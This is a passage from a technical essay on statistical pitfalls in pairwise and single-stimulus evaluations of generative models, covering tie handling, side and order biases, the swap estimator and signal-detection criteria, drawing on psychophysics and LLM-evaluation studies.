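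Suppose raters are undecided on 30% of trials and, when they guess, pick the output on the right 60% of the time. On the other 70% of trials, they prefer model A's output to model B's by 60 to 40, which gives A 42% of all votes (0.7 × 0.6). When A is on the right, guesses add 18 percentage points (0.3 × 0.6), for a win rate of 60%. When A is on the left, they add only 12 points, for a win rate of 54%. If A appears equally often on each side, its overall win rate is 57%.

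Counterbalancing has cancelled the lean to the right, but the guesses still pull the result towards 50%. A's margin is 0.10 among raters with a preference, but forced choice reduces it to 0.07, which lowers A's Elo lead from 70 points to 49. In general, the measured margin is the margin among raters with a preference multiplied by the share of trials on which raters have one.

The figure of 0.07 is fair if the question is how often people would pick A when they always have to choose. But it understates how strongly the raters with a preference favour A, and it doesn't show that nearly a third of the responses were guesses.

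The researcher cannot undo this afterwards, because forced-choice data do not reveal how many votes were guesses. These three accounts all produce exactly 60% when A is on the right and 54% when it is on the left:

| Trials on which raters are undecided | Guesses that go to the right | Informed choices that favour A | A's true lead, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 57% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 0.27 |
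| 50% | 56% | 64% | 0.32 |

If no one is ever undecided, the gap between 60% and 54% comes from a single cut-off that is slightly off centre. In the other two rows, it comes from lopsided guessing. More votes would make both percentages more precise but would not show which account is true.

*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), an earlier paper by the same two psychologists, reports this ambiguity in real experiments. They reanalysed published data in which observers' accuracy depended on whether the stimulus came first or second. A model with an off-centre cut-off and a model with biased guessing fitted the forced-choice data equally well but gave meaningfully different estimates of what observers could perceive.

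Forced choice can make a perceptual effect hard to distinguish from biased guessing. Most people see vertical and horizontal lines of equal length as unequal. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana took data from two observers who compared such lines with and without an "undecided" option, and fitted a model that falsely assumes orientation has no effect on perceived length. With the option, this model fitted very badly. Without it, the model fitted almost as well as the true one, because biased guesses could account for the effect of the illusion.

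### The dispute over a tie option

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana conclude that psychophysicists should stop using forced choice and give observers a third option, "undecided". Fechner let his observers give this answer and counted it as half right and half wrong. The option went out of use when researchers took up signal detection theory.

They think the theory contradicts itself on this point. Its usual model of 2AFC assumes that observers can always tell which stimulus seems greater, but its model of a task where people answer "same" or "different" assumes that they cannot perceive small differences. Experimenters also routinely tell observers in 2AFC tasks to guess when uncertain, which makes sense only if observers are sometimes uncertain.

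In the simulations, each artificial observer did 880 trials with each kind of response. Estimates were more accurate with an "undecided" key than with forced choice, and "same or different" judgements came in between. However, the artificial observers followed the indecision model, so the simulations show only that an "undecided" key helps if people behave as the model assumes.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk made the opposite recommendation, based on their own simulation. They simulated 10,000 experiments on images spaced one JOD apart, with observers who answered "no preference" whenever the difference seemed smaller than about 0.7 JOD. They split each of these votes equally between the two images. The option narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated distances too small, and the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in precision.

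In a simplified version of their set-up, with the threshold fixed at 0.7 JOD, the better image wins 58% of votes, the worse one wins 13%, and 29% are ties. Splitting the ties gives the better image about 73% instead of the correct 75%, so the estimated distance is 0.90 JOD instead of 1.

The two simulations give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about raters who are unsure but have to choose. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulation, forced choices follow the internal difference however small it is, so even a choice made with no confidence contains information, which is lost if the rater presses a tie button instead. In García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's, an undecided observer has no such information and guesses. If this second assumption is right, forcing the choice in the image example would also give the better image 73% on average, but with extra noise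 from the guesses.

To test whether forced choice yields real information when raters feel they are guessing, an experimenter could require a choice every time and then ask the rater whether it was a guess. It does if the reported guesses agree with other raters' confident choices more than half the time.

Developers of training data have another reason to forbid ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), annotators compared responses for a data set used to train reward models. They chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no midpoint. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look more closely at small differences. Annotators could avoid a choice only by marking "neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

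Some evidence supports forced choice. In one study, annotators first rated each response alone on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal ratings for helpfulness, 45.5% still had a consistent overall preference. So people can often choose between two outputs that they score the same, at least on such a coarse scale. This does not show that they could choose reliably when they felt no preference, because two responses can both deserve a three even when one is plainly better.

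Ties still appeared in the data even though annotators had to choose a side on every pair. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. If two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other, the average rounded to zero, a tie. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, and the researchers excluded these even or nearly even splits from training as too uncertain.

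Forced choice can also misrepresent someone who is torn. Flanigan and Si simulated a system that learns one person's priorities from a series of comparisons. In some versions, the person settled hard cases at random, according to a bias, or by always following one priority, while the system assumed that they were weighing all their priorities. The system learned much less accurately by some measures and only slightly less accurately by others. When the person could report indecision, the system needed considerably fewer questions, even if a single response covered both indifference and conflict. The simulated people had well-defined priorities, so it is uncertain how much this option would help with human raters.

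Jepsen and Jensen consider it an open question whether to offer a tie option, although they cite studies in which one gave more precise results. The international standard for paired comparison in food tasting does not include a tie option, but they added one to distinguish systems that sound similar from systems that divide listeners. That is a good reason to offer the option whenever an even split would be hard to interpret. Forced choice is easier to defend when the researcher only needs to know which of two outputs is rated higher and has reason to think that uncertain raters do better than chance.

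### What raters mean by a tie

A tie button is useful only if researchers know why people press it. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong, so a draw moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this interpretation in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Two chatbots may draw because the user asked an easy question, such as the capital of France, and that result isn't evidence of how they would compare on a hard problem.

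Tang and colleagues used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this twice with each of four rating systems, once updating after every vote and once skipping the update after draws. Both times, they predicted the result of every vote, including draws.

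Ignoring draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of data and rating system. The average gain was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the system. With Bradley–Terry ratings of the search chatbots, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. There were three possible results, so guessing would give much less than 50%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer votes.

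This could mean that draws contain little information about ability, as Tang and colleagues believe, or it could reflect how the rating systems use draws. Counting a draw as half a win for each side pulls the ratings together even when one model is clearly better, much as vote-splitting shortened the distances in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulation. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in threshold for draws, had the smallest average gain, which fits this second explanation.

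Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The draw rate hardly depended on how closely the two models in a battle were rated, and was slightly lower only in the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a much stronger link between ties and small preference margins in other Arena data. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. For pairs with a preference margin of 0.1 or less, it was 21.1%. The correlation between the margin and the share of ties was −0.575.

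These results are hard to reconcile. If ties were almost twice as common for close pairs, they should also have been noticeably more common between models with similar ratings, but Tang and colleagues found no such pattern. The studies may define ties differently. Arena has offered both "tie" and "both are bad", and a study that counts both as draws will find more of them. It will also mix cases where two models succeed on an easy prompt with cases where both fail on a hard one, and the failures could hide a link between ties and closeness. For now, it is best to treat a tie as reflecting both the models and the prompt.

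### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

An analyst with ties in the data can discard them, give each model half a vote or use a formula that predicts them. Suppose the raters from the earlier example get a tie button and use it whenever they are undecided. In 100 votes, A wins 42, B wins 28 and 30 are ties. Discarding the ties gives A 42 of 70 votes, or 60%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives A 57 of 100, the same as forced choice gave on average, because guesses also divide evenly between the models after counterbalancing. With the tie button, the researcher also knows that 30 responses were undecided.

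Two extensions of Bradley–Terry give ties a probability of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper argued in 1967 that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie if the difference between two items falls below a threshold, η. This is the zone of indecision again, with logistic noise in place of the bell curve. If A's score is higher than B's by Δ, then

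P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(Δ − η)) and P(B wins) = 1/(1 + e^(Δ + η)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie.

Rao and Kupper's formula breaks Bradley–Terry's rule that the odds of A winning rather than B depend only on their scores. To keep this rule, Roger Davidson in 1970 made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)). A constant, ν, sets how common ties are overall. Both formulas predict the most ties between equally good models and almost none between very unequal ones.

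Applied to the same 100 votes, the four methods give different leads:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead in log-odds | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.41 | 70 |
| Split equally | 0.28 | 49 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.31 | 54 |
| Davidson | 0.41 | 70 |

With only two models, Davidson's formula gives the same lead as dropping the ties, because the lead depends only on the ratio of wins to losses and the ties affect only ν. With more models, ties can also inform the scores, since two models that tie unusually often probably have similar scores. The same model is ahead here under all these methods, but two studies with identical votes could report leads of 70 and 49 points if they handled ties differently.

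Dropping ties sometimes does more than change the scale. In the image example, where the better picture won 58% of votes and the worse one 13%, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 82% and a distance of 1.37 JOD, when the true distance is 1. Splitting the ties underestimated the distance by a tenth. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk accept that modelling ties could remove the bias, but doing so requires knowing how often raters say "no preference" when there is no difference. They suggest measuring this with pairs of identical images.

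The treatment of ties also affects estimates of how large a study must be. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated the margins for Arena's model pairs under several treatments of ties. For a pair closer than 90% of the others, the margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, and a 90% chance of detecting the difference required 186 judgements. With ties split, the margin was 0.105 and the number required was 300. When every tie counted against the same model, the margin was 0.093 and the number was 385.

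Much of the rise from 186 to 300 comes from how the votes are counted. The 186 are decisive votes, and if a fifth of all votes are ties, the researcher has to run about 230 trials to collect them. The figure of 300 was calculated as if half-votes varied as much as whole ones. They vary less, and allowing for this reduces the number to about 240. Splitting ties therefore takes about as many trials as dropping them, so the choice should depend on which quantity the researcher wants to report.

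Modelling ties is harder with real chatbots than with the examples above. Chatbot Arena's original ranking counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot. When *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* applied the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas to Arena votes, the predicted frequencies of ties were off by more than 10%. Each formula has one constant for the whole data set, so it predicts that any two pairs with the same difference in score will tie equally often. The paper then gave each chatbot its own tie parameters and added the contributions of the two chatbots in a pair, so that the constant could vary between pairs. This made the errors for ties about a hundred times smaller and also improved the predictions of wins and losses.

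That result fits the view that ties depend on more than closeness. Some chatbots may give more similar answers than others, or attract easier prompts. The added parameters describe these patterns but don't explain them, so an analyst who wants to know why two models tie still has to look at the prompts or ask the raters. A simpler safeguard is to publish the wins, losses and ties for every pair, so that readers can apply any of the four methods, which they can't do with a single win rate.

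Training on preference data raises the same choice about ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so every pair must have a winner. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 kept only pairs with a clear preference. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to ordinary DPO and labelled one response as the winner anyway, the trained models became worse at translation and summarising. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, they could label these pairs as ties, and training pushed the two responses' scores together. Adding the same pairs then did not make the models worse.

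Chen and colleagues identified these ties by automatic scores, not human votes. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and paired the two with the closest quality scores. For summaries, they picked pairs that an already trained model scored almost equally. The experiment supports keeping pairs of nearly equal quality in the training data, but it does not show what to do with pairs that human raters called ties because they were torn or because the prompt was too easy to separate the models.

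## Order and side effects

A rater's choice can depend on where an output appears, whether the rater reads it first or second, and what appeared in earlier trials. An ordinary side-by-side study mixes these influences. For example, most readers of English read the left-hand output first.

An experimenter can separate position from reading order by revealing the outputs one at a time and varying both. Suppose model A's win rates come out like this:

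| | Raters read A first | Raters read A second |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left | 69% | 65% |
| A on the right | 63% | 59% |

A wins 64% of the votes on average. Being on the left adds 3 points and being on the right subtracts 3, while being read first adds 2 and being read second subtracts 2. If everyone reads from left to right, A wins 69% on the left and 59% on the right. The average is still 64%, but the side bias appears to be 5 points, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from screen position and how much from reading order.

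Reading order can also depend on how quickly each model responds. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two pieces of code from different models, one above the other. The tool shows neither piece until both models have finished. Otherwise, programmers would often read the faster model's code first, wherever it appeared, and shuffling the positions would not cancel the effect.

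### The time-order error

When people compare two identical stimuli presented one after the other, they often judge one to be greater. Fechner described this effect in 1860, and psychologists call it the time-order error. It is positive if people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative if they underestimate it.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020, *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*). Some think that observers perceive the stimuli correctly but favour one of the answers. In the 1970s, two sets of experiments tested this by changing the question, for instance by asking observers to compare the first stimulus with the second or the second with the first. A habit of giving one answer should have produced a different error under each wording, but the error hardly changed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana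 still attribute most of it to biased judgement, including a tendency for undecided observers to guess one answer more often than the other. Hellström and colleagues accept that such guessing probably occurs, but they and most current researchers put more weight on perception and memory.

Evaluators of generative models could use the same test by asking which output is worse on half the trials. On those trials, a rater who habitually presses the right-hand button would seem to favour the left-hand output, while a rater to whom the right-hand output seems better would still favour it.

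In Hellström's own account, people do not compare the two stimuli directly. They blend each one with a reference level, which is roughly what they have come to expect, and the blend can differ between the first stimulus and the second. If both stimuli have the same reference level, the perceived difference is

d = u × [s₁(ψ₁ − ψᵣ) − s₂(ψ₂ − ψᵣ)] + b,

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the subjective magnitudes of the two stimuli, ψᵣ is the reference level, s₁ and s₂ are weights, u sets the scale and b is any bias in judgement. The first stimulus seems greater when d is positive.

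Suppose s₁ is 0.8, s₂ is 1, u is 1 and b is 0. If two equal stimuli are both one unit above the reference level, d is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the second seems greater. If both are one unit below it, d is +0.2, so the first seems greater to the same observer. Hellström and colleagues tested the role of the reference level by asking people to compare short time intervals. When they mixed two standard durations in one block of trials, instead of giving each its own block, the time-order error shifted as the formula predicts.

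The weights also affect sensitivity. In the example, improving the second stimulus by one unit changes d by 1, but the same improvement to the first changes it by only 0.8. Experiments have often found such a difference, usually with finer discrimination when the second stimulus varies.

If people judge text in a similar way, they might favour the second of two good answers and the first of two bad ones. Side bias could then average out to zero over a whole study while still affecting many votes. This is only a conjecture, but a researcher could test it by measuring side bias separately for pairs of good answers and pairs of bad ones.

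### Tests of two-interval forced choice

Forced choice is well regarded in large part because it is believed to remove bias. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested that belief for tasks that present the two stimuli one after the other. They also examined the claim that the procedure leaves the observer's sensitivity unchanged, and two claims about a √2 advantage over yes–no tasks.

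The advantage of a two-interval task over a yes–no task follows from reasoning like Thurstone's. Suppose a signal raises the observer's internal impression by d′ on average, and the impression has a standard deviation of 1. In a yes–no task, trials with and without the signal are d′ apart on average. In a two-interval task, the observer subtracts one impression from the other. The difference averages +d′ if the signal came first and −d′ if it came second, so the two kinds of trial are 2d′ apart. The standard deviation of the difference is √2, so the separation is 2d′/√2, or √2 × d′, standard deviations. With a d′ of 1, an unbiased observer should be right on 69% of yes–no trials and 76% of two-interval trials.

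Yeshurun and colleagues reanalysed 17 two-interval forced-choice experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that the procedure is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. They then ran an experiment comparing two-interval forced choice with two successive yes–no judgements, matched for timing, and the results contradicted both claims about the √2 advantage. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* also reports strong and widespread order effects in its reanalysis of published data.

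Average scores reveal little of this bias. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 1 favours the second interval, with a cut-off 0.3 units off centre. The observer is right on 82% of trials when the signal comes second and on 69% when it comes first. As *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* points out, performance in the favoured interval makes the observer look better than they are. But the average is 75.5%, only half a percentage point below an unbiased observer's score.

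### The influence of earlier trials

The direction of an order effect can depend on the other stimuli in the experiment. Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014), in *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, played people two tones in succession and asked which was higher. One tone, the reference, was always 1000 Hz. For 49 participants the other tone was always higher than the reference, and for another 152 it was equally likely to be higher or lower. The two groups had opposite biases:

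| Other tone | Correct when the reference came first | Correct when the reference came second |
|---|---|---|
| Always higher | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| Higher or lower | 84.4% | 76.2% |

The group in the second row answered "first tone higher" on 49.2% of trials, so a habit of choosing one answer cannot explain its results. Raviv and colleagues propose that listeners have to remember the first tone while they hear the second, and that the memory drifts towards the average of the tones heard so far.

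When the other tone can be higher or lower, this average is close to 1000 Hz. The memory of a reference tone therefore stays roughly where it was, but the memory of a 1040 Hz tone drifts towards 1000 Hz and becomes harder to tell from the reference. When the other tone is always higher, the average might be 1020 Hz. The memory of a reference tone then drifts up towards the tone that follows it, which makes the trial harder. The memory of a 1010 Hz tone played first also drifts up, but away from the reference, which makes the trial easier. Raviv and colleagues took the strength of the drift from an earlier experiment, adjusted only the amount of noise for each participant, and reproduced both biases.

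An evaluation that compares every new model with the same baseline resembles these experiments, because raters learn what the baseline is like. If changing the other stimuli can reverse the bias for simple tones, a correction for side bias from one evaluation may be wrong for another that uses different models or prompts.

An observer's earlier responses also affect later ones. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, reanalysed 187,051 trials by 22 observers in four experiments. In their model, the observer's cut-off could shift with the answers and stimuli of the previous seven trials. This history had a statistically significant influence on 19 of the 22 observers.

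Trial history had the most influence when the stimuli were hard to tell apart. On hard trials, where observers were right 55% to 75% of the time, history accounted for 13.7% of the variation in their leaning that stimulus and history together explained, compared with 1.4% on easier trials. For one observer, it accounted for 48.2% on the hard trials. Predictions from history alone were right on 56.5% of the hard trials, compared with 64.8% from the stimulus alone and 65.5% from both.

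The effect of earlier trials varied among observers. In one experiment they tended to switch from their last answer, and in another they tended to repeat it. When told after each trial whether they were right, most switched answers mainly after mistakes.

Yet correcting for the influence of earlier trials changed the measured thresholds by only about 3%. Biases towards one answer and the other largely cancel, and the remaining effect depends on the square of their size. If the biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, Fründ and colleagues' approximation gives a loss of slope of 0.3² × π/16, or 1.8%. Only one of 54 relevant articles published in two journals in 2011 tested and corrected for dependence between trials.

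An average side bias of zero does not rule out strong effects of the previous trial. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, participants were right on 48.8% of trials with the target in the first interval and 50.9% with it in the second, so they seemed to have almost no preference for either interval. But on trials following a correct "first" answer, the figures were 58.6% and 43.5%, and following a correct "second" answer they were 37.9% and 58.0%. Participants tended to repeat an answer after getting it right and to switch after getting it wrong.

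Opposite biases can also cancel out when averaged across people or experimental conditions. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* reports a left–right bias with a mean of −0.03 across its data set, where 0 means no bias, but a standard deviation of 0.17.

### Side bias in judgements of model outputs

Wang and colleagues found that annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference data set, who had to choose a side on every pair, preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The remaining tasks averaged out as ties. The second response won 53.3% of the roughly 7,100 tasks that did not end in a tie, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap in that many tasks.

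Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the response that annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. The annotators' helpfulness scores point towards the first explanation because they similarly favoured the second response, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, while the first scored higher in 33.9%. But annotators saw both responses when scoring them, so reading order could have influenced the scores too.

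The strength of the preferences suggests instead that presentation order favored the second response. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, so the second won 56% of the slight preferences. It won only 52% of the stronger ones. Order would mainly affect close calls, whereas a general advantage in quality would normally show at least as clearly among strong preferences. The published figures cannot establish which explanation is right, but showing annotators a sample of the pairs in both orders would.

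Suppose raters have the bias these figures suggest, and a laboratory always puts its old model first and its new model second. Even if the two models are identical, the new one wins 53% of decisive votes, a lead of about 23 Elo points. That is more than three times the gap between first and second place on Arena in mid-November 2026. In 1,000 decisive votes, the expected result is 533 to 467, which would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

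Other human data show less bias. Zilinskas and colleagues found an almost even left–right split in the French votes. The margin of error is about 0.3 points, which rules out any sizeable average bias among those voters, though different people could still have opposite biases.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, in data with randomised positions. This figure does not measure side bias if the researchers shuffled the responses after people had judged them, because the shuffling alone would produce an even split.

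In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a translation's position on the screen affected its score. Professional translators assessed Japanese translations of English texts, seeing one to four at a time. They marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The main study covered nine machine translation systems and a human translator, on 97 passages from 38 documents. Position made very little difference to the scores, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected an effect.

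The procedure may explain part of this result. Translators who have to mark errors in every translation cannot easily skim the last one. Visitors to voting sites who compare two long chatbot answers can stop reading at any time, so the result may not apply to them.

Zouhar and colleagues found a small effect of the neighbouring translations. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside a stronger one, and Thurstone had expected such a contrast effect to be slight. Zouhar and colleagues consider the effect smaller than the differences between systems, which is true of most pairs but not all. With three translations on the screen, the two best systems were 0.6 points apart, but two weaker ones were only 0.1 apart. Random selection of the translations on each screen protected these comparisons from the effect, but a study that always showed one system beside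 a strong rival would not have that protection.

The interface can also favour one position for reasons unrelated to reading. In Copilot Arena, programmers pressed Tab to accept the top piece of code and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues randomised the positions to prevent a bias towards either one. Their ranking formula has no term for position, so the ranking relies on this randomisation. They also recorded which model was on top in each of the 11,604 votes, so the bias can be estimated.

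There is little evidence on side bias in people who judge model outputs. It consists mainly of an imbalance with a disputed cause, an even split on a French voting site and a scoring task for professional translators, none of which shows how strongly individual raters favor one side. There is even less evidence on whether one vote influences the next. Researchers who recorded the order of votes could test this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry regression for the side the rater chose on the previous trial.

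### The swap estimator

The surest way to measure side bias is to show every pair in both orders. Let L_A be the share of trials on which raters choose the left output when A is on the left, and L_B the share on which they choose the left output when B is on the left. Then

A's preference margin = (L_A − L_B)/2

side bias = (L_A + L_B)/2 − 0.5.

In the earlier example, A wins 68% of votes from the left and 60% from the right. When B is on the left, raters therefore choose the left output 40% of the time. Half the difference between 68% and 40% is 14 points, which is A's margin. Half their sum is 54%, so the side bias is 4 points. (The regression described earlier does the same calculation on the log-odds scale. There the sum gives the lead and the difference gives the bias, because both figures count wins for A instead of wins for the left.)

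*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) applies this estimator to scores from an LLM judge that compares the work of two coding assistants. A positive score means that the second assistant did better. The score for the end result was −0.39 with Claude Opus 4.7 first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second, and 0.35 with the order reversed. Half the difference is −0.37, a clear lead for Opus, and half the sum is −0.02, the effect of order.

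They also compared two runs of a single model, GLM-5.1. The scores in the two orders were 0.19 and −0.21, so the order effect was only −0.01, but half the difference was 0.20. The model had produced different work in each run, and the judge preferred the same run's work in both orders. Swapping the order removes the order effect, but only collecting more outputs can reduce the effect of chance in what each model produces.

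If the same rater judges a pair in both orders, there are four possible outcomes. The figures from the example could arise like this:

| The rater's two choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 44% |
| B both times | 16% |
| The left output both times | 24% |
| The right output both times | 16% |

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, used this design with both language models and crowd workers, and counted a comparison as biased if the judge picked the same position in both orders. That count needs a baseline, because someone choosing at random would pick the left output twice on a quarter of pairs and the right output twice on another quarter. The difference between the left-twice and right-twice rates is more informative. Here it is 24% − 16% = 8 points, and half of that is the 4-point side bias. The pattern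 was much more lopsided for the LLM judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which picked the first position twice in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position twice in 4.2%.

A small study can cancel a side bias that it has too few votes to detect. With 200 votes, half in each order, the standard error of the estimated bias is about 3.4 points, so a 4-point bias would be hard to distinguish from zero. A researcher would need about 1,800 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of detecting an imbalance as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters may therefore be biased even if a 200-vote study finds no significant side bias.

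### What randomising the order fixes

Random order removes the systematic advantage that fixed placement gives one model, but a strong side bias still moves the average win rate towards 50%. Suppose A would win 64% of votes without any bias, but the raters' preference for the left adds 2 to A's log-odds when A is on the left and subtracts 2 when it is on the right. A then wins 93% of votes from the left and 19% from the right, which averages 56%, so it loses more than half of its margin. With a bias as small as the one HelpSteer2-Preference suggests, the loss is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Side bias with human raters is therefore a minor concern unless the task is so tiring or confusing that many of them stop reading.

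Random order can also be unbalanced by chance. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares writing produced under two conditions, using 30 pairs that were each shown to one annotator in random order. With 30 pairs, random ordering gives a split of 20 to 10 or worse about one time in ten. If raters choose one side 60% of the time when the outputs are equally good, a 20 to 10 split shifts the win rate by about 3 points. If they choose it 53% of the time, the shift is about 1 point.

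Counterbalancing prevents raters' preference for one position from favoring one model, and it requires no extra judgments. In the human evaluation for *RARE* (2026), a study of script writing, five doctoral students each judged 12 pairs for every type of video, and each of the two models came first in six of them. Balancing the order for each rater is better than balancing it only across the whole study, because raters may prefer different sides, and a rater who strongly prefers the left might otherwise happen to see the same model there most of the time.

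The order should still be unpredictable. If the software alternates the sides, putting model A on the left in one trial and on the right in the next, an undecided rater who tends to switch sides between trials will keep choosing the same model. If the sides are shuffled, the same habit splits those votes randomly between the models, which dilutes a real difference but does not create a false one. A good arrangement is to balance the sides within short blocks of trials and shuffle the order within each block.

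Training data are harder to protect from these effects because each pair usually gets a single label. In the table of repeated choices, 40% of pairs have a different winner when the order changes. Some of these reversals come from side bias and others from ordinary indecision, but a label collected in only one order shows neither. Adding annotators doesn't remove the bias if they all see the responses in the same order.

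Over a large data set, randomisation prevents these errors from favouring one model, but individual labels can still be wrong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes a similar point about a learned scorer that had picked up the order of the replies from its training data. Random order balanced the effect across examples but left it in each score. Collecting every label in both orders would expose the doubtful pairs, but it would double the number of judgements. Repeating only the pairs with slight preferences would require fewer, and order is most likely to decide those pairs.

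A bias towards one interval can also raise the thresholds measured by adaptive procedures, which use the responses so far to choose the next trial. Raviv and colleagues used a common one, the staircase. After three correct answers in a row the two tones move closer together, and after a mistake they move apart, so the procedure settles where the listener is right about 79% of the time. If the listener is biased and the order is random, the staircase tracks the average accuracy over both orders. As the tones move apart, this average rises more slowly than accuracy in either order would without the bias. Under the standard model, a listener who picks one interval 64% of the time when the stimuli are equal gets a threshold about 6% too high, and running more trials would not correct the error.

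An adaptive evaluation of generative models uses the votes so far to pick the next pair of models, or stops as soon as one model has a large enough lead. If one model happens to appear in the favoured position several times in a row, the study could end before the opposite order has been shown equally often. The researcher can prevent this by collecting votes on both orders of a pair before updating the scores or checking the stopping rule.

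## Criterion shifts in ratings and real-or-fake tests

In single-stimulus tasks, such as real-or-fake tests and five-point ratings, each answer depends on the rater's criterion, which can shift while the rater's perception stays the same. Swapping sides cannot cancel this bias because each trial has only one stimulus.

### Hits, false alarms and two kinds of rater

In a real-or-fake test, a rater sees a series of images, some photographed and some generated, and labels each one "real" or "fake". Treat "fake" as the signal. The hit rate, H, is then the share of generated images that the rater calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real photographs that the rater calls fake. Signal detection theory converts these rates into sensitivity and criterion:

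d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

where z is the Φ⁻¹ of Thurstone's formula. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that fake and real images make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A rater with a positive c needs strong evidence before saying "fake", and a rater with a negative c says it readily.

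| | Suspicious rater | Trusting rater |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images called fake (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Real photographs called fake (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Generated images that pass as real | 20% | 40% |
| Error rate averaged over real and generated images | 30% | 30% |

These two raters are equally good at telling the images apart, but the trusting one judges twice as many generated images to be real. A developer who reported only the share of generated images judged real could double it by finding more trusting raters, without changing the generator.

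Both raters have the same average error rate because each makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Averaging gives only limited protection against criterion shifts, however. With a d′ of 1.10, the average error is lowest, at 29%, when c is zero. It rises only to 30% when c is 0.29 but reaches 37% when c is 1. The protection also disappears if the researcher counts errors over all images and real and generated images are not equally common. If only a tenth of the images are generated and the raters keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, the suspicious rater is wrong on 38% of the images and the trusting rater on 22%.

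A large criterion shift matters most when sensitivity is high. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 AI models that can interpret images on 198 portraits and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41, against about 2.4 for people in their twenties, but its accuracy averaged over real and generated portraits was 88.6%, level with theirs. It identified all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real ones as AI-generated, giving it a c of −0.97. With a neutral criterion, the same d′ would yield about 96%. The average human criterion was close to zero at every age, while the models' criteria ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, so an averaged error rate that is a safe measure of sensitivity for a human panel may mislead for an AI judge.

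### Limits of d′

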